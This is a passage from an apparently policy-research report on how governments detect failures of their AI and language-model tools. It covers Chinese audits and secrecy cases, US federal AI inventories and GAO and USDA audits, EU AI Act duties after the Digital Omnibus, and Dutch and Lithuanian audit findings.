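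The bureau's previous report, *深圳市2024年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2025), does not mention language models either. It does report that a "smart funeral" system, which manages funeral services, had lost some of its data access logs from before December 2024, and that nobody had ever switched on the functions for recording and exporting data. Such gaps matter for language models because the national guidelines rely on departments to audit the logs of their AI systems, and an auditor can't reconstruct a model's answers if the logs are missing.

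### What discipline inspectors found

As part of the Party's campaign against formalism, central authorities publicize the worst cases as a warning to others. By early August 2026, they had publicized ten that year in three batches, according to Xinhua's *为基层减负 促实干担当* (2026). Local inspectors look for smaller problems. In Shenyang, they made unannounced visits to more than 90 offices and project sites in the first half of the year and found 29.

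In one of the ten cases, the publisher of a state newspaper on traditional Chinese medicine spent 14.63 million yuan on a "smart media" system in February 2020, although its existing systems were basically adequate. According to Xinhua's *3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题，公开通报！* (2026), the leadership had not studied the project properly or decided on it collectively. The blockchain component was impractical and had serious security holes, and the publisher has since stopped using the system. The public notice came more than six years after the investment.

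In an undated circular, the central office for the campaign against formalism criticized Inner Mongolia's housing department, which had spent 12 million yuan on six information systems. The department shut some down as soon as they were finished, and others never worked properly. It had also installed large display screens that were mostly for visitors and usually switched off.

Neither case is known to involve a language model, but the guidelines apply the same anti-formalism rules to AI, so inspectors could already treat an unused chatbot the same way. Through such inspections, they can find systems that waste money or burden staff, but they are much less likely to find a popular, cheap system that gives wrong answers.

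### What the secrecy authorities published

The secrecy authorities have published cases that clearly involve AI. Beijing Daily's *机关、单位到底能不能用AI？* (2026) includes two of them, taken from Baomiguan, the state secrecy administration's social media account.

In the first, a state agency employee called Xiao Wang used a popular open-source AI tool to analyze an internal document. Nobody had approved the tool or assessed its security. The computer was open to the public internet by default and had no password, so attackers could enter the internal network. Somebody using foreign internet addresses then downloaded sensitive files.

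The leak came from the way Xiao Wang had set up the tool, and the model may have worked perfectly. A security check before installation would probably have caught the problem. Installing an AI tool on an office's own machines is supposed to protect confidential material, but it can expose that material if the installer doesn't understand the settings.

In the second case, a researcher called Xiao Li leaked classified information by uploading core data and experimental results to an AI app while writing a report. The authorities say only that Xiao Li was severely dealt with. Guizhou Radio and Television reports a case from a July 2025 notice by the Ministry of State Security. It is almost certainly the same incident, so the two accounts should count as one case.

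Both cases are written as lessons and omit where and when the leaks happened, how long they went unnoticed, and who noticed them first. The first case mentions foreign internet addresses, which suggests that investigators had network records, but these may have been useful only after something else had raised suspicion. The cases show that such leaks happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the leaks are because the authorities choose which cases to publish.

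### Few wrong answers, or few people looking for them?

None of these audits, circulars and secrecy notices describes a case in which a government language model misled a resident. Such a case may well have appeared in a local newspaper or an inspection notice without attracting national attention. Still, it is odd that the issuing bodies report so little about wrong answers when they do report idle screens and badly designed phone menus.

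Perhaps few serious errors reach the public. Many of the systems only draft text for an official to check, and a chatbot that looks up approved documents should fabricate less than one that relies only on its training. Thome found no widespread reports of failures in March 2025, but most of the systems were only weeks old. Models have improved a great deal since then.

But errors do occur. If Futian's own figure of 95% accuracy is right, an office that handles 10,000 requests sends about 500 to the wrong place. Staff may catch these mistakes, or the mistakes may do little harm, since another office can pass on a misdirected request. Wrong advice about a benefit is probably harder to catch and more harmful, because it may never prompt a complaint.

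The other explanation is that nobody has the job of finding wrong answers and publishing them. Auditors look for misspent money, discipline inspectors for waste and pointless work, and the secrecy authorities for leaks. Guardians and department heads might see wrong answers, but they would be reporting on themselves. Journalists could test public chatbots, but much of the Party-controlled press coverage of these systems is celebratory.

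Local governments have a record of hiding bad results. The circular that criticized the medical newspaper also covers false statistics in Fujian province. The national statistics bureau had told the cities of Zhangzhou and Nanping that three places under them were faking data, but the cities still rated those places "excellent" in their annual assessments. Officials who will reward a county that they know has invented its industrial output are unlikely to volunteer the error rate of a chatbot they have praised in public.

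Censorship is probably not the whole explanation. The central authorities named both cities and the newspaper, so they are willing to publish embarrassing failures when doing so serves a campaign. They may have nothing to publish about wrong answers because nobody has measured them.

The second explanation therefore seems more likely, and a province could test it fairly easily. The guidelines already call for departments to keep logs and monitor accuracy, and a shared provincial platform would hold the answers given in every county. Someone outside the departments could check a random sample of those answers against the rules. Shenzhen's auditors could start more simply, by counting complaints about wrong answers as they already do for voice menus.

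## What have inventories and auditors found in the United States?

American federal agencies must publish lists of their AI projects, as Shenzhen has begun to do, and auditors have compared several of these lists with other records. The federal rules don't bind cities or states, but large federal agencies have some of the same problems as local governments. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, individual business units approve their own AI projects, and the staff who keep the agency's list have to find out about them.

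### What agencies have to report

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress required it by law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version.

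Each inventory entry is a "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI for its work, so one entry can cover a tool with five users or one with 50,000. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include tools that are still in development, tools that contractors built for them, and AI features inside other software. Agencies may leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. They may also withhold an entry from the public version when the law allows it, but not to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment.

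The guidance lets an agency report 20 common uses once for the whole organization, however many offices have them. These include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, improving prose, transcribing meetings and generating code. The budget office considers it impractical to list every instance, which seems fair. One of its officials said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. But this shortcut matters a great deal for language models, because it covers the uses that staff most easily begin on their own. If Kingsland were a federal agency, a single agency-wide entry for first drafts could have covered its chatbot-written ordinance without identifying it.

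For each use that an agency lists individually, the form has fields for the problem the tool is meant to solve, the expected benefits, the vendor, the start date, personal data and security approval. It has no fields for how often the tool was wrong, whether it caused an incident, or who noticed. An agency that stops using a tool must keep it on the list for one more year, marked as retired, but doesn't have to give a reason on the form. Even a complete and accurate inventory would therefore not show which systems had failed.

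### When a use counts as "high-impact"

Under M-25-21, agencies have to do much more for a "high-impact" use, meaning one in which the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, health, safety or access to services. Under the memorandum, some purposes are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding who receives benefits, detecting benefits fraud, diagnosing patients and hiring federal employees. An official who disagrees in a particular case has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

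For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment, if necessary by sending it questions and observing the answers;
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in how it performs;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
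- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Several of these duties would help someone notice a failure. Monitoring requires an employee to look for errors, and appeals and feedback let residents report them. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the system. The chief AI officer can exempt small, temporary pilots by certifying them, and can waive individual duties for a specific system.

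Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Michigan's MiDAS would clearly have qualified, because it made fraud findings by itself. The Dutch tax authority could have argued that its risk model only selected applications for staff to examine, and that staff then made the decisions. A caseworker who reads a language model's summary of a file before ruling on a claim could make the same argument, even if the summary left out a fact that would have changed the ruling. The memorandum says that a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not automatically exempt it.

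Some agencies have used the narrower reading. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under the Biden administration's broader test, 85% kept a high-impact label. The other 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

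Agencies have also been slow to document the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, so an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether the safeguards are missing or only undocumented.

### Why the growth rates differ

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says that 56 agencies reported 3,611 individual AI uses for 2025, a total 105% higher than in 2024. Brookings puts the growth at 69%.

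They started from different totals for 2024. The White House's list for that year had 1,757 uses at 37 agencies when it was first released, FedScoop reported at the time. The total later reached 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 69% figure is better because it uses the fuller list, but it still includes a large change at NASA that had little to do with AI use.

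| Comparison | Earlier count | Later count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 agencies, all AI, 2023 to 2024 | 571 | 1,110 | 94% |
| The same 11 agencies, generative AI only | 32 | 282 | 781% |
| Government-wide, 2023 to the first 2024 count | 710 | 1,757 | 147% |
| Government-wide, first 2024 count to 2025 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Government-wide, later 2024 count to 2025 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
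| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The number of uses NASA listed rose from 18 to 425 in one year. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from listing research projects that NASA had previously left out, not from any major change in its work. The year before, a clarification of the research exemption had shortened NASA's and the Energy Department's lists.

The first two rows of the table come from GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). GAO asked the agencies to confirm which of their uses involved generative AI, but classified the Department of Veterans Affairs' uses itself because the department didn't reply in time. GAO chose these agencies because they had publicly reported generative AI in 2023 or 2024, so the nearly ninefold increase can't be assumed to apply elsewhere. More than half of the 282 uses were still being planned, purchased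 or developed.

Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses in the latest federal total were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Of the 56 agencies that submitted reports, only 41 listed individual uses, by Brookings' count. The other 15 probably had none to list or reported only the common kinds of use.

Federal use of AI has almost certainly grown a lot, but the inventories can't show how quickly. They are even less reliable for measuring growth in the use of language models, because a chatbot may spread from one office to a whole department without a new inventory entry.

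### Errors that auditors can see in the list

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the AI inventories of large civilian federal agencies with the instructions for filling them in. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, and 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some entries did not give the tool's stage of development, so readers couldn't tell whether it was an idea or a running system. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

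GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of those agencies to correct their inventories. The corrections were slow. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory in March 2024, and GAO found gaps in that one too. The Department of Agriculture agreed to fix its inventory and expected to finish by December 2024, but its inspector general found serious problems with the 2024 inventory.

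GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later and more detailed report, covers only the IRS, whose inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. GAO checked for blank fields, possible duplicates and inconsistent dates, and compared entries with technical documents where it had them. It found 62 entries with at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no stated status or stage of development.

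A small IRS team used to catch some of these faults by reviewing each entry, which often meant meeting the people who ran the tool. But the team lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in 2025, suspended the reviews, and began accepting entries that had little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Its officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. This seems like the right choice for a team that small, since people can learn from even a partial entry that a tool exists and then ask about it.

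Reading the list this closely can also uncover waste. GAO noticed that five IRS business units had bought at least six projects from different vendors to extract data from paper tax forms. Two other units had each built a tool to analyze the same tax form. Staff on the newer project told GAO they might have saved time and money if they had known about the older one. China's inspectors look for the same kind of duplication when they investigate digital formalism.

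### Tools that are not on the list

To find tools missing from an inventory, auditors need other sources of information. At the IRS, GAO drew on its other audits and interviewed officials in units that seemed likely to have unlisted tools.

Another audit concerned ID.me, a company that checks taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. GAO reported in June 2025 that the company's AI was missing from the inventory. IRS officials said they had not known ID.me was using AI. After GAO's recommendation, the IRS started adding two entries.

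GAO learned in interviews of several more tools in the IRS unit that investigates crimes, where investigators used contractor-supplied tools to gather information online. Officials responsible for tools missing from the inventory said they knew the IRS had rules on AI but didn't know the rules applied to contracted tools. Officials in the criminal unit also worried about revealing sensitive methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more uses.

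The IRS may well have other contracts that involve AI. As of May 2025, its purchasing office had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, and an official said that thousands of documents remained unexamined. A keyword search would help, and an employee who had tried one thought it was feasible. But contracts usually describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology the vendor will use, so a search for "AI" would miss some contracts that involve it.

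Even when agencies list a tool in the inventory, they may do so late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for employees who might misuse its data, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Eleven uses took at least one to two years to appear. Changes to the rules about what agencies had to report caused some of the delay.

For years, the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory, and from 2021 to 2023 it believed it had nothing to report. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found that the agency had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. GAO learned this by requesting internal records, interviewing officials and comparing what they said with what the agency had made public. Officials said the agency missed the system because it had not asked about AI outside the chief information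 officer's department. Any organization could make the same mistake if its departments adopt tools for themselves.

The Small Business Administration introduced a form for all its offices in 2024 and produced an internal list of 21 uses, but it did not publish that list either. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the employees responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The agency published an inventory on March 12, 2026, more than five years after the original order and about six weeks after that year's deadline.

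### Tools that are listed but not approved

An agency can list a tool without anyone having checked that it is safe to use. The best evidence comes from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose 2024 inventory listed 82 AI uses in operation. Federal systems need an "authorization to operate", for which a senior official reviews the security documents and formally accepts the remaining risk. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, examined whether each use had this authorization and whether the department's security database held the documents.

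Of the 82 uses, 73 had started without authorization and were not in the database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors also asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact. The chief information officer's department had not performed or documented the required reviews. The inspectors chose these eight by judgment, so the result can't be applied to the whole list, but the lack of assessments for the most obvious candidates is a bad sign.

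These are failures of control. The inspectors do not report that any of the 82 tools leaked data or gave a harmful answer, and some may be safe. The inspectors blame a decision to put AI adoption ahead of security and governance. That decision has some justification, since officials at another agency told GAO that the authorization process was so complex that it was hard to obtain new technology. But if a department thinks authorization is too slow for low-risk tools, it would be better to create a faster version than to skip it for nearly nine tools in ten.

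The USDA Office of Inspector General could not confirm that the department's list of 82 AI tools was complete. The department compiles the list by asking the people who run AI tools to report them once a year, and the inspectors warn that this can create a false sense of security. They still found that the department had met the requirement to publish an inventory, so an agency can meet it without showing that its list is complete.

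The department agreed to all four recommendations. It promised to introduce an AI checklist for every IT purchase by the end of June 2026, and to develop a process by the end of the year for detecting AI added to systems it has already authorized. The checklist will cover new contracts but not free chatbots. The process could detect writing assistants that vendors add to old software.

The inspection also shows that audits can rely on outdated information. The inspectors worked from July 2025 to March 2026 and used the 2024 inventory because the next one did not come out until January 2026. Some of the entries were well over a year old when the inspectors published their findings in May 2026.

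### New York City's lists

New York City has its own version of the federal inventory. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year the algorithmic tools they use, and each agency certifies its own list. In 2023 an audit by the state comptroller, who is independent of the city government, found tools that agencies had not reported. A follow-up in 2026 found that the city had only partly fixed the problems.

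Certification makes someone responsible for the list, which may encourage more care. But the official who signs usually depends on the same colleagues who failed to mention a tool. An honest official can certify a list that is wrong, as the Small Business Administration sincerely believed it had nothing to report. The comptroller's audits could catch such errors because the auditors did not have to rely on what the agencies reported. The audits also show that fixing a problem can take much longer than finding it, since the city had three years to act on the first audit. Neither this law nor a complete list would have revealed what the MyCity chatbot was telling business owners. The city's own comptroller has audited that system separately.

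In New South Wales, Australia, all ten agencies examined in 2026 kept a register of AI, but only four recorded which systems they had formally assessed. The agencies had got further than the Small Business Administration. Still, the other six registers did not show which tools had gone into use without a proper check, which inspectors were able to discover at the USDA.

### What a self-reported list can detect

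A self-reported list is useful for exposing problems with tools that an agency knows about and is willing to name. Without having to understand how the model works, an auditor can ask for each entry's security approval, impact assessment and test results, and a manager can look for two offices that are paying for the same thing.

The list is much worse at revealing unapproved use. It also misses AI that the agency doesn't know it has, as the IRS discovered with ID.me. More honesty would not have helped there, because the officials didn't know they had anything to report.

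The biggest gap in the official audits is wrong answers. As in China, the audits cover missing paperwork and duplicate spending in some depth but include very little about whether the public received false information. The IRS listed 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. A hypothetical 1% error rate would mean wrong answers in about 250,000 sessions. GAO examined how well the IRS described and managed its AI, but not whether these bots answered correctly. The auditors at the Small Business Administration and the USDA did not test answers either.

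Inventories may not be worth the trouble. They take staff time, which the IRS had trouble finding, and a long list can reassure people who ought to be worried. A small town with one IT employee might do better to spend that time reading what its chatbot tells residents.

Inventories are still worth keeping. The USDA's inspectors could find 73 unauthorized tools only because the department had listed 82. Without that list, they would have had to search a huge organization for AI tools before checking whether anyone had approved them. The inventory was incomplete, but it identified specific tools whose security problems someone could fix.

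Inventories also help when a problem with one model affects many offices. After the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, officials could start with the inventory, where Claude appeared 25 times, according to Government Executive. They could do the same if researchers found a serious flaw in a model. They would also have to search beyond the inventory, because an agency that reports a chatbot only under "first drafts" may not name it.

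A few changes would make inventories much more useful. Agencies could check them every year against contracts, security records and network logs. They could also record the errors found in each system, who or what first detected each one, and when it was detected and corrected. To get honest answers, they would probably have to promise not to punish ordinary mistakes by staff who report an unapproved tool. For the common uses that agencies now report collectively, they could easily add the number of users and the results of an occasional check on a sample of the output, though a line for every employee would be excessive.

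GAO points out that the reporting requirement in the Advancing American AI Act runs only through 2027. Congress will soon have to decide whether to extend it. The budget office's guidance has no end date, but a later administration could withdraw it.

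## What do EU law and national auditors require, and what have they found?

US federal agencies have to report nearly every use of AI, though they can report common uses together. The EU's AI Act instead concentrates its requirements on a few sensitive uses. A town that drafts letters with a language model has almost no duties under the Act. If its welfare office uses the same model to assess benefit claims, the town will have many duties, but these have not yet taken effect.

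The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by at least 16 months. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. Lawmakers mainly cited delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

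### A town drafts letters

Suppose a town of 30,000 people lets its staff use a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters to residents. Under the EU AI Act, the company that offers the chatbot is its provider, and the town is a deployer, meaning a body "using an AI system under its authority" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and originally required deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Omnibus, deployers only have to take measures to support this, and they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty on deployers entirely, but the European Parliament kept this softer version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A short course on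 checking for invented sources would probably be enough for the letter writers.

It is less clear whether the duty covers unapproved use. An employee who drafts an official letter on a private account is working, so the Act's exception for personal activity doesn't apply. But the town could argue that the employee was not using the chatbot under the town's authority.

*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Article 50 duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI began to apply on August 2, 2026. A provider whose chatbot talks to people must make sure they know it is a machine, unless that is obvious. If a town uses a chatbot to draft a letter, it doesn't have to tell the resident who receives it, because the resident is not talking to a machine. If the town put a chatbot on its website under its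 own name, it could count as the provider and would then have to inform residents.

The rule is different for text that a public body publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The town would have to label an AI-written web page about flood defenses unless a person had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for it. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, and those with older products had until December 2, 2026, to start. These marks might one day help an auditor find AI-written text in a town's files, but they may be lost when someone copies a paragraph into a letter.

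The Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for certain purposes in the eight areas listed in Annex III. The areas include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. Annex III does not list writing ordinary letters, summarizing meetings or drafting local laws. If Kingsland were in the EU, the literacy duty might therefore have been the only part of the Act that covered its chatbot-written ordinance.

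### The welfare office assesses claims

Suppose the town's welfare office starts asking the chatbot whether applicants qualify for income support. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits", as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, the Act singles out these decisions because applicants usually depend on the benefits and are in a weak position when dealing with the authority.

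Not every tool in a welfare office is high-risk, however. The European Commission's *Essential Services* works through examples:

- **High-risk:** a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application, a system that flags applications for a fraud check, or one that ranks them by urgency.
- **Exempt:** a chatbot that only looks up facts such as an applicant's age, a tool that summarizes medical reports, or one that translates applications.
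- **Outside the category:** a tool that only recommends which office should handle an application.

In the fraud example, the Commission treats a system that only selects files for staff to examine as high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a family's payments even if a person decides what happens next. This avoids the American dispute over what counts as the "principal basis" for a decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines. A system that profiles individuals in one of the eight areas is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *High risk AI systems*. The Dutch childcare benefits model would almost certainly have been classed as high-risk.

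The exemptions look weaker in practice. The summarizing tool is exempt because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the medical reports before deciding. But the main reason to use a summary is to avoid reading the reports, and a caseworker with forty files may well read only the summary. If it leaves out a diagnosis, that omission effectively determines the outcome of the claim, even though the law treats the tool as a minor aid.

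The line between facts and legal questions is also hard to maintain with a language model. A caseworker can ask a general chatbot for an applicant's age and, in the next message, whether the applicant qualifies. The Commission would exempt a chatbot intended only for the first question but treat one intended for the second as high-risk. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so nobody would notice the change without reading the conversation.

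These examples are guidance and don't bind the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) was open to comment when it appeared in May 2026, so some of the boundaries may change.

#### What the office would have to do

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a public body must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who could be affected and how they might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The Omnibus lets the body reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment and provides for a standard questionnaire, which should help a small office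 a good deal.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties that follow. The town must:

- assign people who have the training and authority to oversee the system;
- monitor how it works, and keep the logs under the town's control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them;
- stop using it, and inform the provider and the authority, if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
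- report any serious incident immediately.

The Act's closest thing to a system for detecting failures is its requirement to report serious incidents, but someone has to identify an incident before anyone can report it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a town would probably have to report a model that rejected applicants because of their nationality. It might not have to report a model that got the income limit wrong and cost some families €50 a month.

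Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands took years to admit that their benefits systems had gone wrong, and a town that deleted its logs after six months would have lost most of the evidence by then. However, the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and a careful office would keep benefit logs for at least as long as people can appeal.

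### Who has to register what

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires a public authority to record its use of a high-risk system in an EU database and bars it from using a system that the provider hasn't registered. Uses in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

Most uses of language models for drafting and summarizing are not recorded in the database. Nobody has to register a general chatbot that writes letters, because it has no high-risk purpose. If a company sells a summarizing tool made for benefit offices and concludes that it is exempt, the company has to register the tool, but the towns that use it do not. A resident could therefore find out that the product exists but not that the local welfare office uses it.

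The Omnibus also shortened the entries for exempt systems. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where it is available. They must still write down their reasoning before they release the system, and national authorities can ask to see it, but journalists and researchers have lost an easy way to spot doubtful exemptions.

### When a town becomes the provider

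The welfare office used a general chatbot for benefits work, which can turn the town from a deployer into a provider under EU law. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* collects the rules on when this happens. Under Article 25, an organization becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

The town would then have to do what the Act normally requires of a software company. It would need a risk management system, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy and security, and a formal assessment that the system complies with the Act. A town of 30,000 people couldn't realistically do this for a language model that someone else built.

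Under the Omnibus, the original provider would have to share technical documentation with the town, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, so most sellers of general chatbots have a reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

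The sensible choice for the town is to buy a product designed for benefit claims or to keep the chatbot away from eligibility questions. That is probably a good result, but it depends on someone realizing that the office has changed the chatbot's purpose. A manager who announces a new AI-assisted benefits process will have to deal with Article 25. If one caseworker quietly starts pasting applications into the chatbot, it is unclear whether the town has changed its purpose, and nobody is likely to raise the question.

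A town that builds its own benefits assistant on a locally run open-weight model and puts it into service under its own name could be the provider from the start, with no company to ask for documentation.

### The dates

| Duty | Drafting letters | Helping assess benefit claims | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | February 2, 2025; weaker since July 27, 2026 |
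| Telling people they are talking to a machine (Article 50) | Only if the public uses the chatbot; the duty is the provider's | The same | August 2, 2026 |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | No | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | No | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Registration by the town (Article 49) | No | Yes, if high-risk | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| Data protection law | If the letter concerns an identifiable person | Yes | May 25, 2018 |

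The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth. Taken literally, the law has required registration since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first section, so towns have little reason to register anything before December 2027.

A public authority has even longer, until August 2, 2030, to comply if a high-risk system is already in service on December 2, 2027, and its design doesn't change significantly. The same extension covers new copies of a type and model that was already on the market by then, so a town could install an older benefits tool in 2028 and use it for two years without a fundamental rights assessment. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside such a tool counts as a significant change of design. If it does, many towns will lose the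 extension sooner than they expect, because vendors often replace models.

The town and the chatbot company may also answer to different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office oversees chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most organizations that use them.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of these dates. The Omnibus makes little change to it beyond allowing the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The GDPR covers the letter writers as well as the welfare office, because a letter to a named resident contains personal data whether or not the system that drafted it is high-risk.

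A public body must assess the effects on data protection before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Using a language model to assess benefit claims would almost certainly require such an assessment. Drafting routine letters might not, but the town would still need a lawful reason to give residents' details to the chatbot's provider and a contract that limits what the provider may do with them, and it usually has neither when an employee uses a free account.

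If personal data leaks, the organization must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. Because of this duty, regulators are far more likely to hear about a leak like Eindhoven's than about bad advice from a chatbot. But a town that can't see what its staff paste into chatbots may never learn of a leak, and so may never have to report it.

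Data protection authorities can demand documents, inspect an organization and order it to stop processing data. In many countries, they can also fine public bodies. Italy's authority fined the city of Trento €50,000 in January 2024 over two AI projects that analyzed street recordings and social media posts, and ordered it to delete the data. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of nationality data in the childcare benefits system. Neither case involved a language model, but both show that regulators could act before the AI Act was in force.

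Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, now request AI Act documents from the national supervisor instead of directly from the town. They keep any powers they have under other laws, so a data protection authority can still go directly to the welfare office.

The GDPR is much less useful against wrong answers. It requires data about people to be accurate, which would help a resident whose file contains an invented debt. But if a town's chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline for a housing subsidy, the error doesn't involve personal data, and the data protection authority has no obvious reason to intervene.

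### What auditors found in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit counted the central government's AI systems in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Seventy organizations reported 433 systems, including experiments. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Only 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register, which opened in December 2022.

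Agencies had no general legal duty to use the register at the time, so leaving systems out was not necessarily a violation. But 95% of the systems were missing even after the childcare benefits scandal, so voluntary registration doesn't work well. The auditors relied on what the organizations told them, so the true share registered was probably even lower than 5%.

The review covers central government, so its figures don't apply to Dutch towns. At the city level, Amsterdam has been testing language models itself, as Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Values to Benchmarks*. They compared more than 30 models on Dutch-language tasks and rated them on accuracy, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data.

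Accuracy here means answering factual questions correctly, while honesty means telling the user when the model cannot or should not answer. A model could do well on accuracy and badly on honesty. This matters for a public office because an official can work around "I don't know" more easily than around a confident mistake. The city's experts, who helped choose the criteria, said they could accept a model that failed to answer as long as it made its limits clear.

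Samson and colleagues also interviewed 18 people at the city of Amsterdam about how projects choose a model. Depending on the project, engineers, product managers or policymakers might make the choice. Even the technical staff had trouble interpreting standard test scores, and some teams wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. A clerk in a small town therefore has little chance of interpreting the test scores, which is a good argument for the public comparison Amsterdam has released.

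To keep the testing affordable, the researchers used small sets of questions for some measures, and many of the models are from 2025 or earlier. The experts also wanted to know how well models answer from the city's own documents, but the first version doesn't test this. The ratings can therefore help a town pick a model, but they don't show how often its own chatbot misleads residents. Amsterdam is a large city with its own AI researchers, and few other places could have done this work themselves. The AI Act doesn't require a town to test a chatbot that only drafts letters.

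### What auditors found in Lithuania

Lithuania's national audit office, Valstybės kontrolė, also looked at local government in *Dirbtinio intelekto valdymas viešajame sektoriuje* (May 2025). Auditors surveyed 163 public bodies, including every ministry and municipality, then gathered more information from 22 bodies that said they were running AI projects or had done so.

Among those 22 bodies:

- 18 had not identified or assessed the risks of their AI;
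- none had carried out an impact assessment or had a plan for reducing the risks;
- nine had not made any employee responsible for the AI project;
- only one had a set process for recording where the data in its AI systems came from.

None of the 13 ministries that answered kept data on the AI in the systems they managed, so nobody could have compiled a national list from their records. In 2019, Lithuania became the second EU country to write an AI strategy, but the government never formally approved it.

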